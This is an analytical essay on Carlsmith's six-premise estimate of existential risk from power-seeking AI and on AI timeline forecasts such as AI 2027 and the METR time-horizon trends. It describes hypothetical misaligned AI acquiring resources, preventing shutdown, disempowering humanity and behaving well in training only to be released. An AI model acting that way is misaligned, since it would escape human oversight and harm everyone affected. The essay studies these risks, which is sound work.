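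The argument depends on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. An AI system that plans well and has the wrong goal would have a reason to acquire money or computers and to stop people from switching it off. A damaged nuclear plant spreads contamination, but it doesn't act to stop people from cleaning it up. Carlsmith's argument ends in existential catastrophe, which doesn't require extinction.

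### Six premises and their product

In plain words, with the probability that Carlsmith gave each one, the premises are:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would achieve: 65 per cent.
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems: 80 per cent.
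3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use: 40 per cent.
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total: 65 per cent.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 per cent.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

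The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 per cent. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six premises. Using low and high values for every premise, he got results from about 1 to 40 per cent, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent without publishing new values for the premises.

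None of the six factors is small, so correcting any one of them can raise the total only so much. Premises 3 and 5 could be too low by a factor of 2.5 at most. Someone who thinks the risk is far above 5 per cent therefore has to disagree with Carlsmith about several premises, while someone who thinks it is far below 5 per cent only has to assign one premise a very low probability. Grilo's nuclear estimate, by contrast, includes a factor of one in a million, and an error in that factor alone could make the total far too low.

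### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders, including philosophers, forecasters and AI safety researchers, to review the report. In its questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it asked for probabilities because it considered even rough ones better than words such as "plausible". Carlsmith (2021) collected twelve reviewers' answers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and later added those of a group of superforecasters. The table shows these probabilities as percentages, with the product of each row.

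| Source | 1: built by 2070 | 2: incentives | 3: hard to align | 4: $1 trillion of damage | 5: loss of power | 6: catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 69 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
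| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | no answer | 1.7 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

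The twelfth reviewer, an anonymous computer scientist, gave answers too ambiguous to multiply. Wallace's product treats premise 6 as certain.

The highest and lowest products differ by a factor of about 3 million, a range as wide as that of nuclear extinction estimates. Nearly all of that range comes from David Thorstad's estimate. His product is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and premises 3 and 5 account for 84 per cent of the gap on a logarithmic scale. He doubted that capable systems would tend to seek power at all (premise 3) and that a loss of human power would be permanent (premise 5).

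The rest of the table is more informative, because no single person dominates it. Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland have products of 30 per cent or more, while Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel are at or just below 0.5 per cent. Taking the geometric mean of each group's answers splits the gap between them exactly:

| Premise | Low group | High group | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: built by 2070 | 27% | 75% | 2.7 | 22% |
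| 2: incentives | 80% | 93% | 1.2 | 3% |
| 3: hard to align | 24% | 80% | 3.3 | 26% |
| 4: $1 trillion of damage | 57% | 92% | 1.6 | 10% |
| 5: loss of power | 24% | 90% | 3.7 | 28% |
| 6: catastrophe | 61% | 98% | 1.6 | 10% |
| All six | 0.46% | 45% | 98 | 100% |

Three premises account for three-quarters of the gap: when the systems arrive, how hard they are to align, and whether humanity can recover from a serious failure. The result doesn't depend much on who is in which group. The same premises account for 72 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the total across all rows except Thorstad's and the superforecasters'.

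The reviewers gave quite different reasons for their estimates. On alignment, Ben Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. David Wallace suspected that people won't be able to build such capable systems until they understand the systems' goals, in which case they would solve capability and alignment together. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic reviewers, compared hoping that alignment will be easy to hoping that a new program will have no bugs.

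Leopold Aschenbrenner expected many competing AI systems, better cybersecurity and control over computing power to make it fairly easy to recover from AI failures. Daniel Kokotajlo thought there were many ways to get no useful warning. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argues that few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to disempower humanity. He also expects that the world would fail to learn from a smaller disaster if one happened, as he thinks it did with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith replied that much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had a large effect on nuclear power, and that a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would probably lead to research bans and threats of war. But he found Soares's argument about capability persuasive enough to consider raising his probability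 for premise 5.

### The superforecasters

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment, with funding from Open Philanthropy, asked a group of superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) reports that they gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for each of the first three premises, which by themselves would have doubled his total, but much lower probabilities for the last three. They gave premise 5 a probability of 5 per cent instead of Carlsmith's 40, which alone divides the total by eight.

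So they saw about a 10 per cent chance that misaligned AI would do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, but expected humanity to regain control in 19 out of 20 such cases. Better evidence about how hard alignment is would do little to narrow their disagreement with Carlsmith, since they already thought it was harder than he did.

The superforecasters also gave premise 6 only 40 per cent. Carlsmith regards this as an ethical question, on which a good forecasting record carries little authority. That seems right, because no event could show whether an answer was correct. Whether a world run by machines would be a terrible loss depends partly on what the machines value and whether they have experiences that matter. Replacing the superforecasters' 40 per cent with Carlsmith's 95 per cent would more than double their total estimate, to 0.5 per cent.

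Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the group because its written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he was unsure how much to trust forecasters on questions so far in the future. Two of the group's estimates are also hard to reconcile. The forecasters gave an 80 per cent chance that AI meeting premise 1 would exist by 2070, but only a 40 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the same date. Both could be right because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith questions whether the difference justifies so large a gap.

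### Distributions instead of single numbers

Alex Bates, a health economist who writes online as Froolow, tried to account for the uncertainty in each premise in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022). Bates searched two online forums for models that gave a probability for every step to an AI catastrophe, and found eleven. These were Carlsmith's model and ten reviews of it, so the seemingly varied estimates all shared one structure.

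Bates then surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's premises, assuming that AGI would be invented at some point, and added a question to separate out-of-control AI from deliberate misuse. Bates averaged the answers to each question by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Multiplying these averages gave an 18.7 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Bates then used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied to the question of why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another's answer to the second, and so on, then multiplied them. After 5,000 repetitions, over half of the products were below 3 per cent and about 5 per cent were 50 per cent or more. One very low answer makes the product small, and high answers can't compensate, because multiplying by a probability can't increase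 the product. Bates's headline figure, again a geometric mean of odds, was 1.6 per cent.

Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk* objected mainly to its average of 1.6 per cent. The essay's own results gave a 7.6 per cent chance that the risk was above 35 per cent. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 per cent to the overall probability, so it can't be 1.6 per cent. The arithmetic mean of the simulated risks was 9.65 per cent.

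This criticism is correct. The original method suits the question of alien life because it estimates a number of civilisations, which can average five billion even when there is a 50% chance that none exist. In Bates's model, the product is already a probability, so its arithmetic mean is the overall risk. When a computer draws each answer independently, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the answers' arithmetic means, however widely the answers vary. The choice of average produces the low headline estimate, and it also explains much of why Grilo's is low.

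A second problem with drawing the answers independently is that it separates beliefs that tend to occur together. In the reviewers' table, people who think alignment is hard also tend to think recovery is hard. Ten reviewers and Carlsmith gave a number for all six premises. Multiplying each person's six numbers together gives a mean of 15.9 per cent, but mixing their answers at random lowers the mean to 7.4 per cent.

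Bates replied that the distribution mattered more than the choice of average, and gave the example of buying a house with a 10 per cent risk of fire each year. If the buyer learns that a bad electrician wired some of the houses, the risk is either 50 per cent or 1 per cent, and these call for very different precautions. Finding out which kind of house it is would help the buyer more than refining the 10 per cent estimate. This is a good reason to study the premises that separate safe worlds from dangerous ones.

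In Bates's simulations, Carlsmith's fifth premise, on whether a misbehaving system could take power from all of humanity, was the most useful for distinguishing the two kinds of world, though the difficulty of alignment also helped. Premise 5 also divided the respondents most clearly. Self-described experts put it at 76 per cent on average, compared with 57 per cent for the whole group, and this difference explains most of the gap between their overall estimates.

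### Does multiplying many stages make the answer too low?

The main objection to this approach comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance. His mistake was more likely to assume that Trump, after winning four stages, would still have at most an even chance at each of the other two.

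Yudkowsky's first point, which Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is that people update too little when they only imagine that an unlikely stage has happened. Suppose AI developers and governments are either competent or incompetent, with even odds. Each of three failures has a 90 per cent chance if they are incompetent and a 10 per cent chance if they are competent. Considered separately, each failure has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying these gives a 12.5 per cent chance of all three. But the first failure is strong evidence of incompetence, which makes the others more likely. The correct probabilities, each assuming the earlier failures have happened, are 50, 82 and 89 per cent, and their product is 36.5 per cent.

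There may also be several ways to reach an outcome, so not every listed stage has to happen. For example, someone might release a dangerous system by accident even if nobody found it attractive to use. Carlsmith accepts this point, which came up in the same exchange with Kaufman, and calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound.

Soares adds that people who want to look reasonable avoid extreme probabilities. If they give each of *n* stages a probability near 50 per cent, the overall estimate will be near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, or about 1.6 per cent for six stages and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between these figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of premises.

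Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent. It also gives about 5 per cent, but he had chosen the numbers to be consistent with the longer version, so the agreement isn't an independent check. He also restated the argument as a series of ways things could go well. Soares objected that this version favours survival just as much, because any one of six pieces of good luck is enough. If each had even odds, humanity would survive in 63 cases out of 64.

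Soares would rather list the things that must all go right. In one example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a careful research culture. If their probabilities are 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival is 22.5 per cent. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, gives a much longer list and puts the chance of ruin above 90 per cent.

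The same fallacy can work in reverse. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes to disaster will make disaster look nearly certain. Soares concedes that the items on his list are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their probabilities. He thinks humanity's general competence connects them, and he rates that competence very low. Carlsmith doubts that survival requires every item, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy version of the problem. A commenter on Soares's list noticed an unstated premise, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. This is close to premise 5, on which the reviewers disagree most.

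Yudkowsky goes too far when he concludes, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, that nobody should reason in stages like this. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, and some outcomes do need many things to happen. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he also replied that a person who refuses to break a claim into parts may overlook how many parts it has.

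The disagreement is partly about where the burden of proof lies. In another comment on the draft, a reader notes that a 5 per cent risk means 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the reader found far too confident.

The size of the bias is partly measurable, because some people gave both a product and a direct estimate:

| Source | Product of the premises | Direct or shorter estimate | Ratio |
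|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 69% | 77%, from three premises | 1.1 |
| Bates's 42 respondents | 18.7% | 23.2% | 1.2 |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% | 1.5 |
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 1% | 5 |

In every row the product is lower than the direct estimate, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. Multiplying medians may explain some of the superforecasters' difference, and Kokotajlo's direct estimate also reflects some deference to other pessimists. But correcting for the bias would change a typical estimate by a factor of between 1.1 and 5, while the reviewers' products differ by a factor of about 170 even without Thorstad's. The reviewers also all used the same six stages, so the choice of structure can't explain most of their disagreement.

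It could still make all of them too low or all of them too high. Commenters suggested that Bates run the analysis on several models and weight the results, but almost nobody had written down a second model. A more recent attempt, *AI Survival Stories* by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from the claims that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. It then sorts the ways either claim could be false. Each of these is a layer of protection, and disaster requires every layer to fail, so the probability is again a product. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that even someone with no idea how strong the layers are should put the risk higher than it first appears, because of how the layers relate to each other. The layered model divides up the steps differently, but someone must still judge how likely each layer is to hold.

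### Which premises have events overtaken?

By December 2026, the first two premises were largely settled. Carlsmith's first premise requires AI to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, engineering and hacking. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Soares had written that good theorem proving and programming would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". The least certain part of Carlsmith's premise is how well these systems understand what they could gain from power.

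Carlsmith's main doubt about premise 2 was that planning might not be very useful, so that narrow tools would handle most tasks. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and act over many steps, and these agents write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, so there is clearly a strong incentive to build them.

Setting both premises to 100 per cent raises Carlsmith's original total from 5.1 to 9.9 per cent, close to his revised figure. The change has the greatest effect on reviewers who expected slow progress. Wallace's total rises from 1.7 to 21 per cent and Garfinkel's from 0.4 to 1.7 per cent, while the superforecasters' total rises only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. The gap between the low and high groups shrinks from 98-fold to about 30-fold. On a logarithmic scale, three-quarters of the gap remains.

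This update probably understates the change, because the probabilities of the later premises also depend on when the systems arrive. When Carlsmith put premise 3 at 40 per cent, he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. A reviewer who expected decades of preparation should therefore raise the probability of premise 3 as well as premise 1, unless researchers have learned more from working with real systems than they would have in the lost decades.

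The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. Developers release systems even though their methods for aligning and monitoring them are still imperfect, which supports the part of the premise about systems that look attractive to use. But this doesn't show that far more capable systems would seek power, or that preventing this would be much harder than building them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) identifies a precondition that is easier to study, namely that a system knows it is an AI and can tell training from real use. Without that knowledge, a system could hardly behave well in training just to be released.

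No misaligned AI has yet come close to causing the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4, which is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. This is only weak evidence of safety, because systems that might be capable of it are so new. Carlsmith expected a good number of smaller accidents first, so if capable systems were used for many years with few accidents, that would be a reason to lower his 65 per cent estimate.

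Premise 5 is about what people would do after a kind of disaster that has never happened. It accounts for the largest share of the gap between the high and low groups, and of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. Almost nothing that has happened since 2021 provides direct evidence about it.

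## Which assumptions drive forecasts of when AI will reach human level or beyond?

Carlsmith's first premise is about timing, and the reviewers' probabilities for it ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. Researchers call forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability "AI timelines". Many timelines come from an explicit calculation, so a reader can change one input at a time and see how much the forecast date changes.

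### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution, and when someone could afford it. Cotra used biological reference points, or anchors. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years, and all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed perhaps 10⁴¹. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates between these extremes, for training a neural network comparable to a brain. The most influential input to those estimates was how long the network must work before it gets feedback on its performance. Cotra considered values from one second to a billion seconds (about 30 years), and the computation needed rises in proportion. If the supply of computation, counting better algorithms, grew tenfold every four years, each thousandfold increase in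 that delay would postpone the date by 12 years. Cotra's median was about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040, partly by adopting a less demanding threshold, an AI that could automate AI research.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario in which, during 2027, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent, or far better than people at nearly everything. One of the two methods in its timelines model extrapolates the time horizon of AI models, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models then had a horizon of about an hour, and the longest horizon had doubled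 roughly every seven months since 2019.

One method in the AI 2027 timelines forecast extrapolates AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Its inputs are today's horizon, the horizon at which AI could replace an AI company's best programmers, the current doubling time, and how that doubling time will change. The forecast gives a little under half the probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal argued that this curve largely fixes the answer in advance, because it reaches infinity on nearly the same date wherever it starts.

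More recent figures show the effect. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Suppose the target is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. That is 74 times as long, or log₂ 74 ≈ 6.2 doublings:

- At 3.6 months each: 6.2 × 3.6 ≈ 22 months
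- At 7 months each, the older trend: 6.2 × 7 ≈ 43 months

If the first doubling takes d months and each later one is shorter by a share s, then n doublings take

T = d × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) / s

With d = 3.6 and s = 0.1, the target is 17 months away. As n grows without limit, T approaches d / s = 36 months, so on this curve the horizon becomes infinite in three years. The table gives the waiting time in months for other starting points and targets.

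| Horizon today | Target | 7 months per doubling | 3.6 months per doubling | 3.6 months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 2,000 hours | 43 | 22 | 17 |
| 27 hours | 20,000 hours | 67 | 34 | 23 |
| 27 hours | 2 million hours | 113 | 58 | 29 |
| 1 minute | 2,000 hours | 118 | 61 | 30 |

The last row illustrates titotal's point that measuring today's AI more carefully hardly affects the superexponential curve's forecast. If today's best AI could manage only one-minute tasks, the 3.6-month trend would push back the forecast date for year-long tasks by 38 months, while the superexponential curve would push it back by only 13 months.

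Whether the doubling time is 3.6 or 7 months is parameter uncertainty, since either value gives a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Whether successive doublings get shorter is structural uncertainty, because it changes the shape of the curve, and the range from 22 to 43 months does not account for it. The steeper curve also has its own uncertain parameter, the 10 per cent by which each doubling shortens. At 5 per cent, the curve reaches the target in 20 months and infinity in 72 months. At 20 per cent, it reaches them in about 13 and 18 months.

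Past data barely distinguish exponential from superexponential growth. The horizon went from about 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, or 4.8 doublings in 20 months. This would have taken 17 months if the doubling time had always been today's 3.6 months, and 23 if it had shrunk to that level as the superexponential curve assumes. Another year of data may not help much. By November 2027 the superexponential curve would be only 1.4 times as high as the exponential one, while METR (2026) gave one leading model an upper bound 2.3 times its central estimate. After two years the curves would differ by a factor of 14, which is enough to tell them apart, but by then the more alarming forecast would already have come true or failed.

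In his reply to titotal, Lifland conceded several errors but defended the shape of the curve. He argued that an AI that can do a one-year project may need few new skills to do a two-year one, whereas going from one minute to two might require many. And if AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its time horizon is infinite by definition, so a curve that reaches infinity isn't absurd. This is a good argument that doubling times will shorten at some point, but not that they already have, or that each is 10 per cent shorter than the last instead of 5.

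Part of the difficulty is measuring AI progress by how long tasks take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up in those years may come from the scale. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to linear, so the scale can't explain the rapid growth since then.

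### The successor model

In December 2025 the same group, now called the AI Futures Project, replaced its model. The new model uses effective compute (training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) and simulates how AI that helps with research speeds up later progress. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

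By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Kokotajlo had made two main changes. He cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the horizon required, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years of work to one. Starting from a horizon of one hour, reaching three working years takes 12.6 doublings, or roughly 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the target to one year reduces the wait to 44 months, so the shorter doubling time accounts for about three-quarters of the reduction. A wait of 44 months would still end in late 2029, well after Kokotajlo's new median. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from the accelerating part of the model.

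The group was unhappy with the time horizon as a basis. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that disagreement about the superexponential trend can produce "vastly different predictions". In August they therefore added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. With Kokotajlo's values it has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings of 5 months each. The result is May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

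| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None (uplift of 2 now, doubling in 5 months, 20 needed) | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | spring 2030 |
| Uplift now is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | September 2028 |

Of these inputs, present uplift matters most and required uplift, the hardest to define, matters least. The evidence on present uplift is contradictory. The value of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The value of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. A better experiment could narrow that range, which makes present uplift a more useful input than a horizon nobody can specify.

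All the methods gave similar dates, which the group found mildly encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods set only one quantity, the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, and share the rest of the model.

Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland use the same model, but they disagree far more about how long AI might take if progress is slow than about how soon it could arrive. Their 10th percentiles all fall in the first half of 2027. Their medians are November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), and their 90th percentiles range from April 2030 to October 2070.

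### What the data of 2025 and 2026 did to the inputs

Early results fell short of the predictions in "AI 2027". In August 2025, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 25 minutes at 80 per cent reliability. A commenter pointed out that the scenario's superexponential line reached four hours by the end of the year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In July they raised this estimate to about 75 per cent.

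The doubling time kept falling. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This decline fits a superexponential curve, but it also fits a one-time change in how companies train their models, after which growth would settle at a new constant rate or slow down again.

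The doubling time seems well measured. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, but at 3.6 months per doubling, that would shift a forecast by only about four months. The analysis could not rule out that METR's hardest tasks went to its most skilled human testers, which would be more serious because it would also make the measured growth rate wrong. In its January 2026 set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

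Test tasks may also be a poor guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google on tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the observed ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. If real work lags by a constant factor of 33, the delay is five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. Naam argues that the lag is also growing. That would be a bigger problem for short timelines, because adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecast.

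### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

The assumption that changed forecasts most in late 2026 was how much AI speeds up AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. They concluded that its Claude models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

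The published evidence is weaker than the conclusion and consists mainly of an index that combines many test scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed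 by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

The AI Futures Project's model did badly against this finding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took METR's figures to imply that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 (80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group then kept only the model runs that matched the new figure. In these runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

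Selecting runs in this way assumes that the model is right and the failure came from uncertainty about its parameters, but a wrong model could have produced the same surprise. The group looked for errors in the model that would explain the failure and reached no firm conclusion. Its simpler extrapolations, which leave out some or all of the feedback from automation, gave dates from July 2027 to mid 2028. Several use Anthropic's own data, so they are not independent of each other or of METR's report.

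Whether AI really caused the acceleration depends on a chain of assumptions that Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computation for training. To double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally,

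pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experimental compute)

and a pace of 2 to 3 then requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff reported a similar figure, 12, in informal polls.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the assumption that experimental compute stayed on trend, because a company would want to give its researchers more compute as they became more productive. By Cotra's formula, progress at 2.5 times the pace requires 6.25 times the labour, but only 3.1 times if experimental compute has also doubled relative to its trend. Tadepalli adds that if AI sped up labour sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answers imply a labour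 speed-up of only about 1.3 times, enough to raise the overall pace by 10 to 12 per cent. Tadepalli thinks the true speed-up is slightly higher.

The dispute is over one number, with estimates ranging from 1.3 to 12. Tadepalli's objection about compute is strong, since Anthropic could settle it by publishing how much computation went to experiments. The survey comparison is weaker, because it concerns a different company and respondents had to imagine trades they will never face.

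*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the METR report is strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than Davidson expected. Davidson considers it only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computation for experiments could still slow research later.

### The pretraining data

A second set of company data appeared in November, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it does so. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after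 that, about seven times as fast.

The record covers only 13 models, and the steep part covers less than a year. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests an explanation that involves no AI speed-up, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the underlying pace. That average is very roughly 0.05 a year, twice the earlier slope, whereas the steep part is seven times the earlier slope. If OpenAI was catching up, the line should flatten once the backlog runs out, and a few more models should show whether it does.

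Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A flatter loss curve would therefore not prove that AI progress as a whole had slowed.

### How much of the gap is definition?

After METR's report, all the AI Futures authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. A panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave much later dates.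 Its milestone was AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

| Milestone | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | three AI Futures authors, August 2026 | medians from November 2027 to January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures authors, November 2026 | probably 2027 |
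| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures authors, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | experts, spring 2026 | median 2050 |
| The same | superforecasters, spring 2026 | median 2047 |

The definition of human-level AI can move a forecast by decades. Forecasts of 2028 and 2050 could differ because one is about AI that can do a programmer's job and the other is about AI that can do all of an economy's office work. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The change in wording moved the date by 69 years, even though the two milestones are close to logically equivalent.

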